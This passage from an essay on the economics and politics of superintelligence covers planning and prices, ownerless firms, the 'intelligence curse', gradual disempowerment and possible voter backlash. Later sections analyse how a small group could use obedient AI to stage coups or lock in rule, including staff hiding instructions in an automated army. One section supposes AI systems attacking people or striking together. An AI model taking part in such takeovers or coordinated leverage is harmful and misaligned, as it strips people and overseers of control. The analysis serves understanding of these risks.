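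Ishizaki and Sugiyama concede that the holders could create a society in which everyone shares the benefits and nobody is ruled, but they think this unlikely because people engaged in such a fiercely competitive race wouldn't be so idealistic. Competition may explain why developers guard their technology during the race, but it is weak evidence of what a winner with no remaining rivals would do. Ishizaki and Sugiyama seem to recognise how much would depend on the winner's character, since they plead for the holders to have an exceptional education in ethics and human happiness.

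"Communism" is also an odd name for the result, because Marx's communism requires common ownership and here a handful of people hold the most important means of production. The features that remind Ishizaki and Sugiyama of communism are censorship, control of speech and rule from above, which they associate with Russia and China. "Oligarchy", meaning rule by a few, fits at least as well. The economist Paul Krugman already applies that word to the present. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that existing extremes of wealth and political power will magnify AI's harms. The name matters because people guarding against communism may watch for nationalisation and miss a private company acquiring the same power.

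### Could superintelligence replace prices?

A ruler or a democracy with a superintelligence might try to centrally plan the economy. Economists argued for decades about whether that is possible. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He argued that if the state owns all the factories, machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and planners can't tell which way of making something is cheapest.

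Suppose an engineer can build a bridge with either 100 tonnes of steel and 10 units of compute, or 50 tonnes of steel and 40 units of compute. The second design saves 50 tonnes of steel but uses 30 more units of compute. If a tonne of steel is worth half a unit of compute in its other uses, the steel saved is worth only 25 units, and the first design is better. If a tonne is worth a whole unit, the second is better. This exchange rate depends on everything else people could make with the steel and the compute, so the engineer can't work it out by studying the bridge.

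In *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, Salerno reads Mises as claiming that socialist planning is literally impossible, not merely inefficient or short of local knowledge.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, raise it if factories ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Managers of state factories would use these prices to choose the cheapest methods. In an essay published in 1967, Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for prices directly, and described the market as a pre-electronic calculating device.

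Superintelligence could presumably settle the calculation problem in Lange's favour, but Friedrich Hayek (1945) had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that calculation is only part of the problem. The calculation starts from facts about what people have, can do and want, and no single mind has all of them. Much of the relevant knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Official statistics omit such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

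Prices let people act on facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises and users all over the world economise on tin, though hardly any of them know why.

Hayek adds that even a single mind that knew everything would have to give each resource a number reflecting its importance for all the planner's goals. Otherwise it would have to redo the entire plan after every small change. A superintelligent planner could therefore do without markets, but it would still need something like prices in its calculations.

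Superintelligence would also weaken part of Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather local knowledge. Idle machines and half-empty ships are easy to report automatically, and in a fully automated economy, machines would generate most such facts. A human manager of a state factory might understate its capacity to get an easier target, but a planner could inspect a machine manager's records directly.

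Finding out what people want is harder. Suppose 100 people would like to live in one of ten flats with a sea view. If the planner asks how much they want one, everyone has a reason to say "very much". If each person instead has 1,000 points a year to spend on everything, those who care most about the view will bid the most for it. This brings back prices, although nobody works for wages or owns capital. A superintelligence might instead predict each person's wishes from their past behaviour, but people would have to accept its predictions.

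More computing power doesn't resolve conflicts between people's aims either. Damming a valley may give a city cheap electricity but flood a village. A superintelligence could forecast the effects in great detail, but somebody would still have to decide how much the villagers' homes should count. The holders would make that decision under broken communism, while voters might make it in a democracy.

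All this assumes one planner. If several owners each had a superintelligence, none would know the others' plans, and each might have good reasons to hide its own. Making the superintelligences more intelligent wouldn't help much, because each would then have to predict more intelligent rivals. Prices let such owners trade without revealing their plans, so markets would probably last as long as ownership stayed divided. Whether prices survive therefore depends more on who owns the machines than on how well the machines calculate.

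### Markets that no longer need people

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo fears that markets would survive superintelligence but people wouldn't benefit. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines superintelligence arriving in a world where governments leave markets almost entirely alone. In this scenario, the machines do what their programmers intend, so the danger comes from competition between firms.

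Firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep. For all firms together, Pueyo writes these retained earnings as

RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is output, w·L is the wage bill, i·K is what firms pay to the households that own their capital, δ·K is wear and tear, and g is tax. Firms that keep more grow faster, so over time the economy fills up with firms that pay as little as possible to workers, owners and governments.

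Wages fall to what people need to survive and work, or to zero. Pueyo doesn't assume that human work will disappear, because machines need scarce minerals while human bodies are made of common elements. Instead, AI-driven advertising might leave people addicted to both work and consumption.

The owners lose out too. A firm that pays half its earnings to shareholders falls further and further behind one that has no shareholders and reinvests everything. Pueyo compares people who draw profits from such an economy to parasites, because they take resources from a system that can outthink them and does not depend on them. Eventually firms trade only with each other, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

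Bostrom has suggested that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that such a share might buy very little if most of the growth were in things like online services while food stayed scarce. Firms competing for the land and energy needed to produce food could then push food prices out of people's reach.

This conclusion doesn't fully follow, because an owner who reinvests everything grows just as fast as a firm with no owner. Competition of this kind works against people who spend their profits, not against ownership itself. Ownerless firms would also need someone to provide their first capital, and they couldn't raise more by selling shares. Existing shareholders have the legal power to demand a payout or dismiss the managers, human or artificial. They would lose out only if the law stopped protecting them, or if ownerless firms grew so large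 that the human share of the economy became trivial, which could happen gradually and legally.

Pueyo sees some hope that this threat might lead the rich to support a different economic system, because they can often shield themselves from pollution or poverty but here would eventually share everyone else's fate. Pueyo recommends degrowth, a movement that wants rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth and to share more. One tool would be a "common good balance sheet" that rates firms on their social and environmental conduct, so that buyers and governments could favour the better ones. Firms that paid good wages and used few resources would then grow fastest.

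In the same tradition, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. It proposes treating AI as a commons, capping the use of natural resources, and favouring systems that work as tools over ones that act independently. It also proposes that AI aim for good enough results instead of maximising anything.

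Both proposals face a difficulty that follows from Pueyo's own argument. If firms that maximise growth outcompete the rest, countries that restrain their firms risk being overtaken by countries that don't. Pueyo accepts that markets would need international democratic control, and that it would have to be in place before a point of no return that might precede superintelligence. But if countries could cooperate that closely, they could also agree on the capital tax that Trammell and Patel want, and their economies could keep growing.

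### Four classes instead of two

Milanovic's picture is closer to the present. Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, expects property law to stay as it is and AI to take over much of the work but not all of it. That leaves four classes in rich countries:

- **A surplus population** that employers no longer want, living on lifelong benefits and cheap streamed entertainment.
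- **Service workers** in jobs that AI can't yet do, on low or moderate pay and always at risk of replacement.
- **People rich in both wages and capital.** About 3% of Americans are now in the top tenth for both.
- **The extremely rich**, who might number in the thousands.

This society is much less stable than the one Ishizaki and Sugiyama describe. Milanovic thinks a surplus population of 15% or 20% of the labour force would cause political trouble even if the benefits were adequate, because people with nothing to do have time to plot. Some of the very rich might lead them against the rest of the rich. He cites the fall of the Roman republic and the feuds between oligarchs in post-communist Russia. AI could also ruin some investors by making their assets obsolete, and these former capitalists would join the discontented.

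Without a large middle class, rich countries might become more turbulent than poor ones. But Milanovic's sketch, like Marx's surplus, depends on some people still having jobs. If AI took over the remaining work, the service workers would join the surplus population, while the third class could live on its capital. The resulting split between owners and non-owners would come closest to Ishizaki and Sugiyama's two classes, though with far more people at the top and no single group in command.

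In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) considers three responses: a guaranteed income, shares in the top AI companies that citizens can't sell, and nationalisation. The last two could distribute income in much the same way, but nationalisation would give the state control of the companies as well as their profits. Milanovic thinks this control is a stronger argument for nationalisation the more dangerous AI turns out to be. It would also put a government in the same position as Ishizaki and Sugiyama's holders. Citizens' shares would avoid this but leave the companies free to race each other.

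### Abundance for everyone

Post-scarcity writers expect machines to make goods so cheap that it hardly matters who owns what. Ray Kurzweil predicts that technology will achieve communism's goals this century without a revolution, through cheap manufacturing, plentiful materials and designs that anyone can copy. He expects abundance to make ownership unimportant, whereas Marx expected common ownership to come first and lead to abundance.

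The post-scarcity argument is most convincing for things that people can copy at almost no cost, such as software, films and medical advice. Even with a free design, building a robot still takes metal, energy and space. Low production costs also don't guarantee low prices. If the families who own every well in a desert agree to act as one seller, water can stay expensive however cheaply they pump it. Prices fall towards cost only if owners compete, or if the public owns some of the wells. The post-scarcity argument therefore depends on an assumption about ownership, that nobody can keep others away from the machines or the materials.

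John Maynard Keynes expected economic growth to solve the problem of scarcity, but he worried in 1930 that mankind would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose", which would be a problem even for people with everything they needed.

Land could become extremely valuable compared with manufactured goods. In one scenario that the physicist Max Tegmark describes, property rights survive, and people who want nothing to do with machines live comfortably without working by leasing a small plot to them. People who own no land would not have this income, and landowners would keep it only as long as their far more intelligent neighbours respected their property rights.

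## Would people keep their rights if nobody needed their work?

A landlord can collect rent only because courts and police will act against a tenant who refuses to pay. The rights to vote and to strike also depend on other people honouring them. People honour these rights partly out of habit and respect for the law, and partly because rulers need ordinary people's work, taxes or military service, which gives ordinary people political leverage. If superintelligence removed that need, a government could break its promises to them with little harm to itself.

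### What people can withhold

A strike works by costing the employer money. When the drivers at the delivery firm described earlier go on strike, the vans stand idle and the owners lose their $700 a day, so they have a reason to settle. If the vans drive themselves, they keep running without the drivers and the owners lose nothing.

The same is true of a whole economy in the simplest version of Restrepo's model. A strike reduces total income only by the wages the strikers would have earned, and the owners' income stays the same. Workers could therefore keep the legal right to strike but gain no bargaining power from it.

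Other arrangements also depend on things that people could refuse to provide:

| | What employers or rulers need | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | Staff who turn up | Refuse to work without an agreement |
| Social insurance tied to jobs | Healthy workers and contributions from their wages | Claim benefits as something they have paid for |
| Government funded by taxes on wages | Revenue, and people productive enough to provide it | Evade the taxes, or demand a say in how the money is spent |
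| Mass armies | Large numbers of willing soldiers | Refuse to enlist, or refuse to fire on a crowd |

Good pay would not make up for a loss of leverage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise wages. But it warns that this could endanger democratic government if workers own little of the capital.

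*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) recounts how military technology has shifted leverage before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later armed a much larger part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Autonomous drones could reverse this by letting a government field an army without recruiting soldiers.

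### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains from building schools, because educated people earn more. If AI does the work, schools bring in no extra tax. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

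Their argument applies even to jobs that people want humans to do. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but that preference gives a government no financial reason to pay for schools. Many jobs in the relational sector that Imas describes, including teaching and nursing, depend heavily on public money.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Governments of resource-rich countries can fund themselves from resource income instead of taxing people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and because oil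 states still need human soldiers and officials.

One proposed warning sign is a change in where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By itself, this is a poor warning sign, because Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share that Norway, one of the best governed, gets from oil.

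### What oil states show

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, find that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

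This supports the idea that leverage matters, but the leverage came from people's ability to revolt, not their economic usefulness. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They add that a ruler who buys people off can always go back to repression.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Bad government may instead make countries dependent on oil, by preventing other industries from developing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for resource wealth to lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did start to obstruct democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who collects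 the money. AI profits that stayed with private companies might make a government dependent on those companies rather than independent of everyone.

Existing institutions also matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

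Norway's good institutions survived its oil windfall, but Norwegians still do the country's work, pay most of its taxes and staff its army. Its example therefore doesn't show that good institutions can survive when citizens lose that leverage. Even the oil states that need their own citizens least still need workers, often migrants.

### Why elites shared power

Carvalho builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent revolution. The theory has to explain why the elites gave up power when they could have handed out money instead.

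Suppose people can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a recession. The rulers promise everyone $1,000 a year, but they have a reason to pay only when a revolt is possible, so the promise is worth about $100 a year on average. People who expect to gain $500 a year from a revolution will reject that promise. Giving them the vote can satisfy them because it lets them claim the $1,000 in the other years too.

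*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites some evidence for this. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat. The paper also gives the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

Other explanations give revolt a smaller role. Sometimes one faction of the elite extended the vote to more people to gain an advantage over another. Elites may also have feared democracy less as incomes became more equal, because voters had less reason to tax the rich heavily. Rivalry between elites could continue after automation and still give some of them a reason to seek public support, but rising inequality would give them more reason to fear democracy.

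Carvalho's essay has no formal model, but a numerical example can illustrate its logic. Suppose a welfare programme would cost the elite $10 billion a year, and that without it there is a 10% chance each year of unrest that would cost them $200 billion. The expected loss from unrest is $20 billion a year, so the programme is cheaper. If AI reduces the chance of unrest to 1%, the expected loss falls to $2 billion a year, and the elite saves money by not funding the programme.

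Carvalho argues that the threat of unrest would shrink. Unrest would no longer stop production, and surveillance would make protest harder. Research he cites found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced it. People absorbed in virtual worlds might also lose interest in politics. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income.

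That conclusion is too strong. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the possible damage grew with it, unrest could cost the elite $20 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $200 billion, 20 times the cost of the $10 billion programme. Slight fear or slight generosity could then be enough for a very rich elite to pay for the programme. But growth doesn't make power easier to share, because an elite that gives up control of the government loses as much power in a rich economy as in a poor one. Carvalho's argument is therefore more convincing about votes than about income.

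He also expects the rich to depend less on everyone around them. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, and a steward and a blacksmith to keep the estate running. A family that owns a car factory today pays taxes when it sells cars and hires staff. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, the government would have no sales or wages to tax. It could still tax the factory itself, but only if it were strong enough to collect.

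### Losing influence without a coup

Drago and Laine, and Carvalho, describe powerful people acting in their own interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them.

They distinguish two ways in which people keep large systems working in their favour. One is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of the systems' need for people, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues trace what would happen to three systems if that need disappeared:

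- The economy now produces what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI systems earned and directed more of the money, production would shift towards whatever they bought, such as more computing infrastructure.
- Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on would no longer need healthy human followers.
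- States rely on officials and soldiers who can question an order. Machines that always obeyed would remove this check, and laws drafted by AI might become too complicated for people to use.

Competition drives all three changes. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that requires it falls behind its rivals. Each system can also weaken the others, for instance when companies use their growing profits to lobby for looser rules. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's enormous need for computing has already strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, meaning influence over its own regulators.

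If people live on government payments instead of wages, they lose leverage over the state and the state gains leverage over them. A basic income could therefore make up for lost wages while leaving people less able to defend their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but have little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways but who remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the more severe outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

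Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedbacks that make things worse, as if people would not react to their own decline. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the professionals AI threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were, and that countries will respond differently. For example, the European Union's labour protections might soften a shock that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.

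This makes a smooth, worldwide slide less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the power loom, but the screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still needed them to write scripts. Such strikes are most useful before machines can do the work, when many people may not yet see a reason to strike.

### Could voters stop it first?

Voters can remove a government even if no employer needs their work. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026) that people shut out of an AI boom may be furious enough to stop it from arriving.

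Hall saw anxiety about AI but no real backlash yet. In an April poll that asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. He guesses that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Past elections suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and a two-point swing would have changed the result in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from times when the economy was also weak in other ways, so they may not hold in a boom.

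Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so this hasn't happened. But the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast 6% unemployment in 2030 if AI advances rapidly, which would be just enough for it to happen. In May, Hall could find no bill in Congress or the state legislatures that proposed populist responses to mass job displacement. Since then, even without the job losses, Senator Sanders has introduced radical bills to take half the shares of the largest AI companies and to ban superintelligence.

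The backlash might also reach far beyond people who lose their jobs. Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. Someone in a secure job may vote differently because a neighbour was laid off or a daughter can't find a first job.

Angry voters might prefer limits on automation to a basic income. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties, and looks for an explanation in what work gives people besides money. Limits on automation would be a reasonable choice for voters who want to preserve their leverage, because people who keep their jobs can still withhold their work.

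Hall doubts that AI companies can design a fair settlement in advance. Americans won the New Deal, the social reforms of the 1930s, through strikes and the threat of something more radical. He compares the companies' proposals to the "enlightened absolutism" of monarchs who granted reforms without sharing power. He suggests instead commitments that take effect automatically, such as profit-sharing that starts when unemployment reaches a set level. People could then negotiate while employers still need them, even without knowing how many jobs will go. But a future government would have to enforce the agreement after people had lost much of their leverage.

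AI could also make citizens more powerful. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, and that individual users control. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may gain more from good AI legal advice than a landlord who already has lawyers. AI might also help large numbers of people organise. These gains are most plausible in courts and elections, where the side with more compute doesn't automatically win, as it might in a physical confrontation with a government.

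*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold compute as workers can withhold labour. If they controlled a fifth of all compute and switched it off together, output and tax revenue might fall by about a fifth, which no government could ignore. But in Restrepo's simplest economy, the citizens would bear the whole loss of income, and the owners of the other four fifths would lose nothing. The keys would give citizens more leverage if they controlled machines that other people's machines depended on.

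### Rights without a job

People's rights would survive full automation only if they came with citizenship, and many protections depend on work instead. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of paid work, and many Americans get health insurance through an employer. Minimum wages and rules against unfair dismissal cover only people who have jobs. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, employers face few comparable rules or costs when they use AI. Stronger labour rights could therefore encourage employers to replace people faster.

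**Income.** Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, advise against requiring people to work for social services, and say that a collapse in demand for labour may require new ways of distributing income. They also warn of a loop in which inequality weakens democracy, which then does less to reduce inequality. Reforms would therefore be easier to pass early.

The rules for payment would matter as much as the amount. If officials could stop a critic's income, they would have more power over that person than an employer has today, because the critic couldn't find another job. Equal payments that no official can withhold, or shares that people own outright, would reduce this danger.

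Employees can sue over unfair dismissal and customers can sue over broken contracts, but someone with no job and little money has fewer contracts to enforce. That person would need legal standing as a citizen to challenge an agency whose software cancels a payment or a company that cuts off an essential AI service. If the law became too complex for people to understand, they would also need an AI lawyer that acted in their interests. Winning a case would still help only if somebody enforced the judgment.

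Most democracies already give adults a vote whether or not they work. That vote has less influence if wealthy donors decide which candidates and policies are considered. Bell and Korinek recommend reforming campaign finance and letting citizens decide how to spend part of the public budget.

Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot (sortition), as ancient Athens chose its councils and juries. Randomly chosen citizens would owe nothing to campaign donors and would probably share the interests of ordinary people. They would have less expertise than professional politicians, but Carvalho thinks this will matter less when AI can advise them. However, they would then depend on whoever trained the AI.

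A country can grant some rights without others. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Because these rights depend on citizenship, the migrants who do much of the work get neither the benefits nor a say. Drago and Laine expect immigration to become even harder once rich countries no longer need foreign workers.

### Should AI workers have rights?

A few writers would extend some rights to AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can, mainly to protect people. Without such rights, they argue, people and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the resulting conflict harms both.

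Trade could change this. If an AI would gain 5 units from a successful attack but earns 1 unit a year by trading with people, more than five years of peaceful trade would be worth more to it than the attack, provided it cares enough about the future. It can earn that income only if the law lets it keep property and enforce contracts. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect on its own. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for property and contract rights on the grounds that they would help an economy full of AI workers produce better results.

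The benefits of AI rights for human workers seem small. An AI that could refuse a job might demand more than the cost of its compute, making it a slightly more expensive competitor. But a translator who charges $300 is hardly better off if the AI's price rises from $3 to $5, and competition between copies of the AI would tend to push the price back down. Property rights could also let AI systems come to own much of the economy. A government that taxed them, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, would have another source of revenue that didn't depend on people.

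The proposal also departs from safe management, because people who fully controlled an AI wouldn't need to give it a reason to stay peaceful. The proposal works only while people have something worth trading. In Restrepo's model they always do, because each person's work saves some compute, but that saving becomes trivial relative to the rest of the economy. AI workers with the right to refuse a contract could stop nearly all production by striking together, which human workers could no longer do.

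## Could a small group with superintelligence rule everyone else?

A government that no longer needs its people's work still has to deal with rival governments, large companies and its own officials. To rule everyone, a small group would have to overcome these as well. Most arguments that it could do so are based on the group having a lead in AI.

### How a short lead could become a large one

Suppose two AI projects improve at the same speed, but one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, six months contain six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable. An intelligence explosion could therefore create a huge gap in capability even if the lead stayed at six months.

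But 64 times the capability may not bring 64 times the power. In the bakery example, where output depends equally on baking and delivery, 64 times as much baking only doubles output. A country with 64 times its rival's AI researchers but the same factories might gain about as little. A country with 100 nuclear warheads can deter one with 6,400, because no country wants to lose 100 cities. In other contests, a small advantage is enough. For example, an army that can only just break its enemy's codes can still read all the messages.

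The gap would also close if progress levelled off, because the rival would reach the same ceiling six months later. The leader would have to use those months to hold the rival back or take something it couldn't regain. An advantage large enough for complete world domination is called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought speculates that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. Chan and colleagues give a narrower example, in which a state turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in cyberspace. They note that in mostly digital fields AI can speed up defence as well as attack, so a rival slightly behind might still protect itself.

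A lead in missile defence could matter more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear-armed state with truly effective defences could strike first without fearing retaliation. The smaller country's 100 warheads would no longer protect it. But the leader would have to build those defences before its rivals caught up, and they might notice the defences being built.

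### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, because more output pays for more machines to do the work. Output then follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k determines how quickly growth speeds up. Suppose k is 0.05, country A starts out twice as large as country B, and the two neither trade nor copy each other:

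| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

If both grew at the same steady percentage rate, A's share would stay at 67%. The formula gives infinity for year 10, but like the infinity in the standard model of AI research, this isn't a literal prediction.

Real countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. To leave everyone else behind, a country would need to produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States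 about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold from a quarter.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Copying is a bigger obstacle, because countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without repeating the research. This helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who have the workers and machines to build new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make American companies richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

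A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. That might protect designs, but rivals could still buy a robot and take it apart.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, then has nine months before rivals catch up. Everyone else has about $400 trillion of capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion within the nine months. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital stopped growing. Forethought later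 judged the faster case more plausible, since the company might have AI well beyond AGI before it started building.

### Taking over a government

Taking over an existing state could be much quicker than outgrowing it. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a takeover needs, citing *AI-enabled coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, each with a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is about 0.004%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.

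MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several groups that might take control of an automated army. A foreign enemy could hack it, staff at the company that built it could hide instructions in it, and leaders already in office could turn it against their opponents. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret or privileged access to the best AI might use it to persuade key decision-makers. These scenarios all assume that the machines obey whoever controls them.

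A leader already in office seems to have the easiest route to such rule, because the state gives them authority over its army and officials. Obedient machines would also end the leader's dependence on human supporters, who can desert or stage a coup.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of AI project to become a world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and has the force to take it over. This protection would weaken if that government came to rely on the company's AI to run its army or tax office.

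### One authority for the whole world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it can't make a great power obey.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's broken communism would be a singleton if the holders of superintelligence acted as a single decision-maker.

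A singleton could prevent arms races, which independent states may be unable to stop. But its mistakes would affect everyone. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

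Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. This trend is fairly weak evidence, since large political units also break up, as the European colonial empires did.

### Why a regime might last longer than before

Lock-in means that a group makes its rules and values so secure that later generations can't change them. No regime has managed this, because regimes can fall in many ways. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of falling to a coup, and a 1% chance each of falling to a revolt, a foreign enemy or a succession struggle. The total risk is about 5% a year, so the regime lasts about 20 years on average. If obedient machines prevented coups and revolts, the risk would fall to 2% a year and the average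 would rise to about 50 years. To last thousands of years, the regime would have to remove nearly all the other risks too.

AI might help with each of them. Surveillance and lie detection could identify dissenters before they organised. A singleton would have no foreign enemies. To avoid a struggle over the succession, a leader could leave the government to AI systems with fixed instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged. A ruler could copy both the instructions and the AI officials that follow them.

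MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe ways to lock in values without a dictator. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Religious believers might use advances in neuroscience to make themselves or their children unable to lose their faith.

Such regimes could plausibly last much longer than today's, but the case for permanence is weak. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a common objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. The blog Cold Takes relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but its later post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the argument's weakest points and calls the blog's earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Fixed instructions also need interpretation when circumstances change. For example,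 a law of inheritance wouldn't settle who should own what if people stopped dying, and whoever decided such questions could gradually change the regime.

### Why power might stay divided

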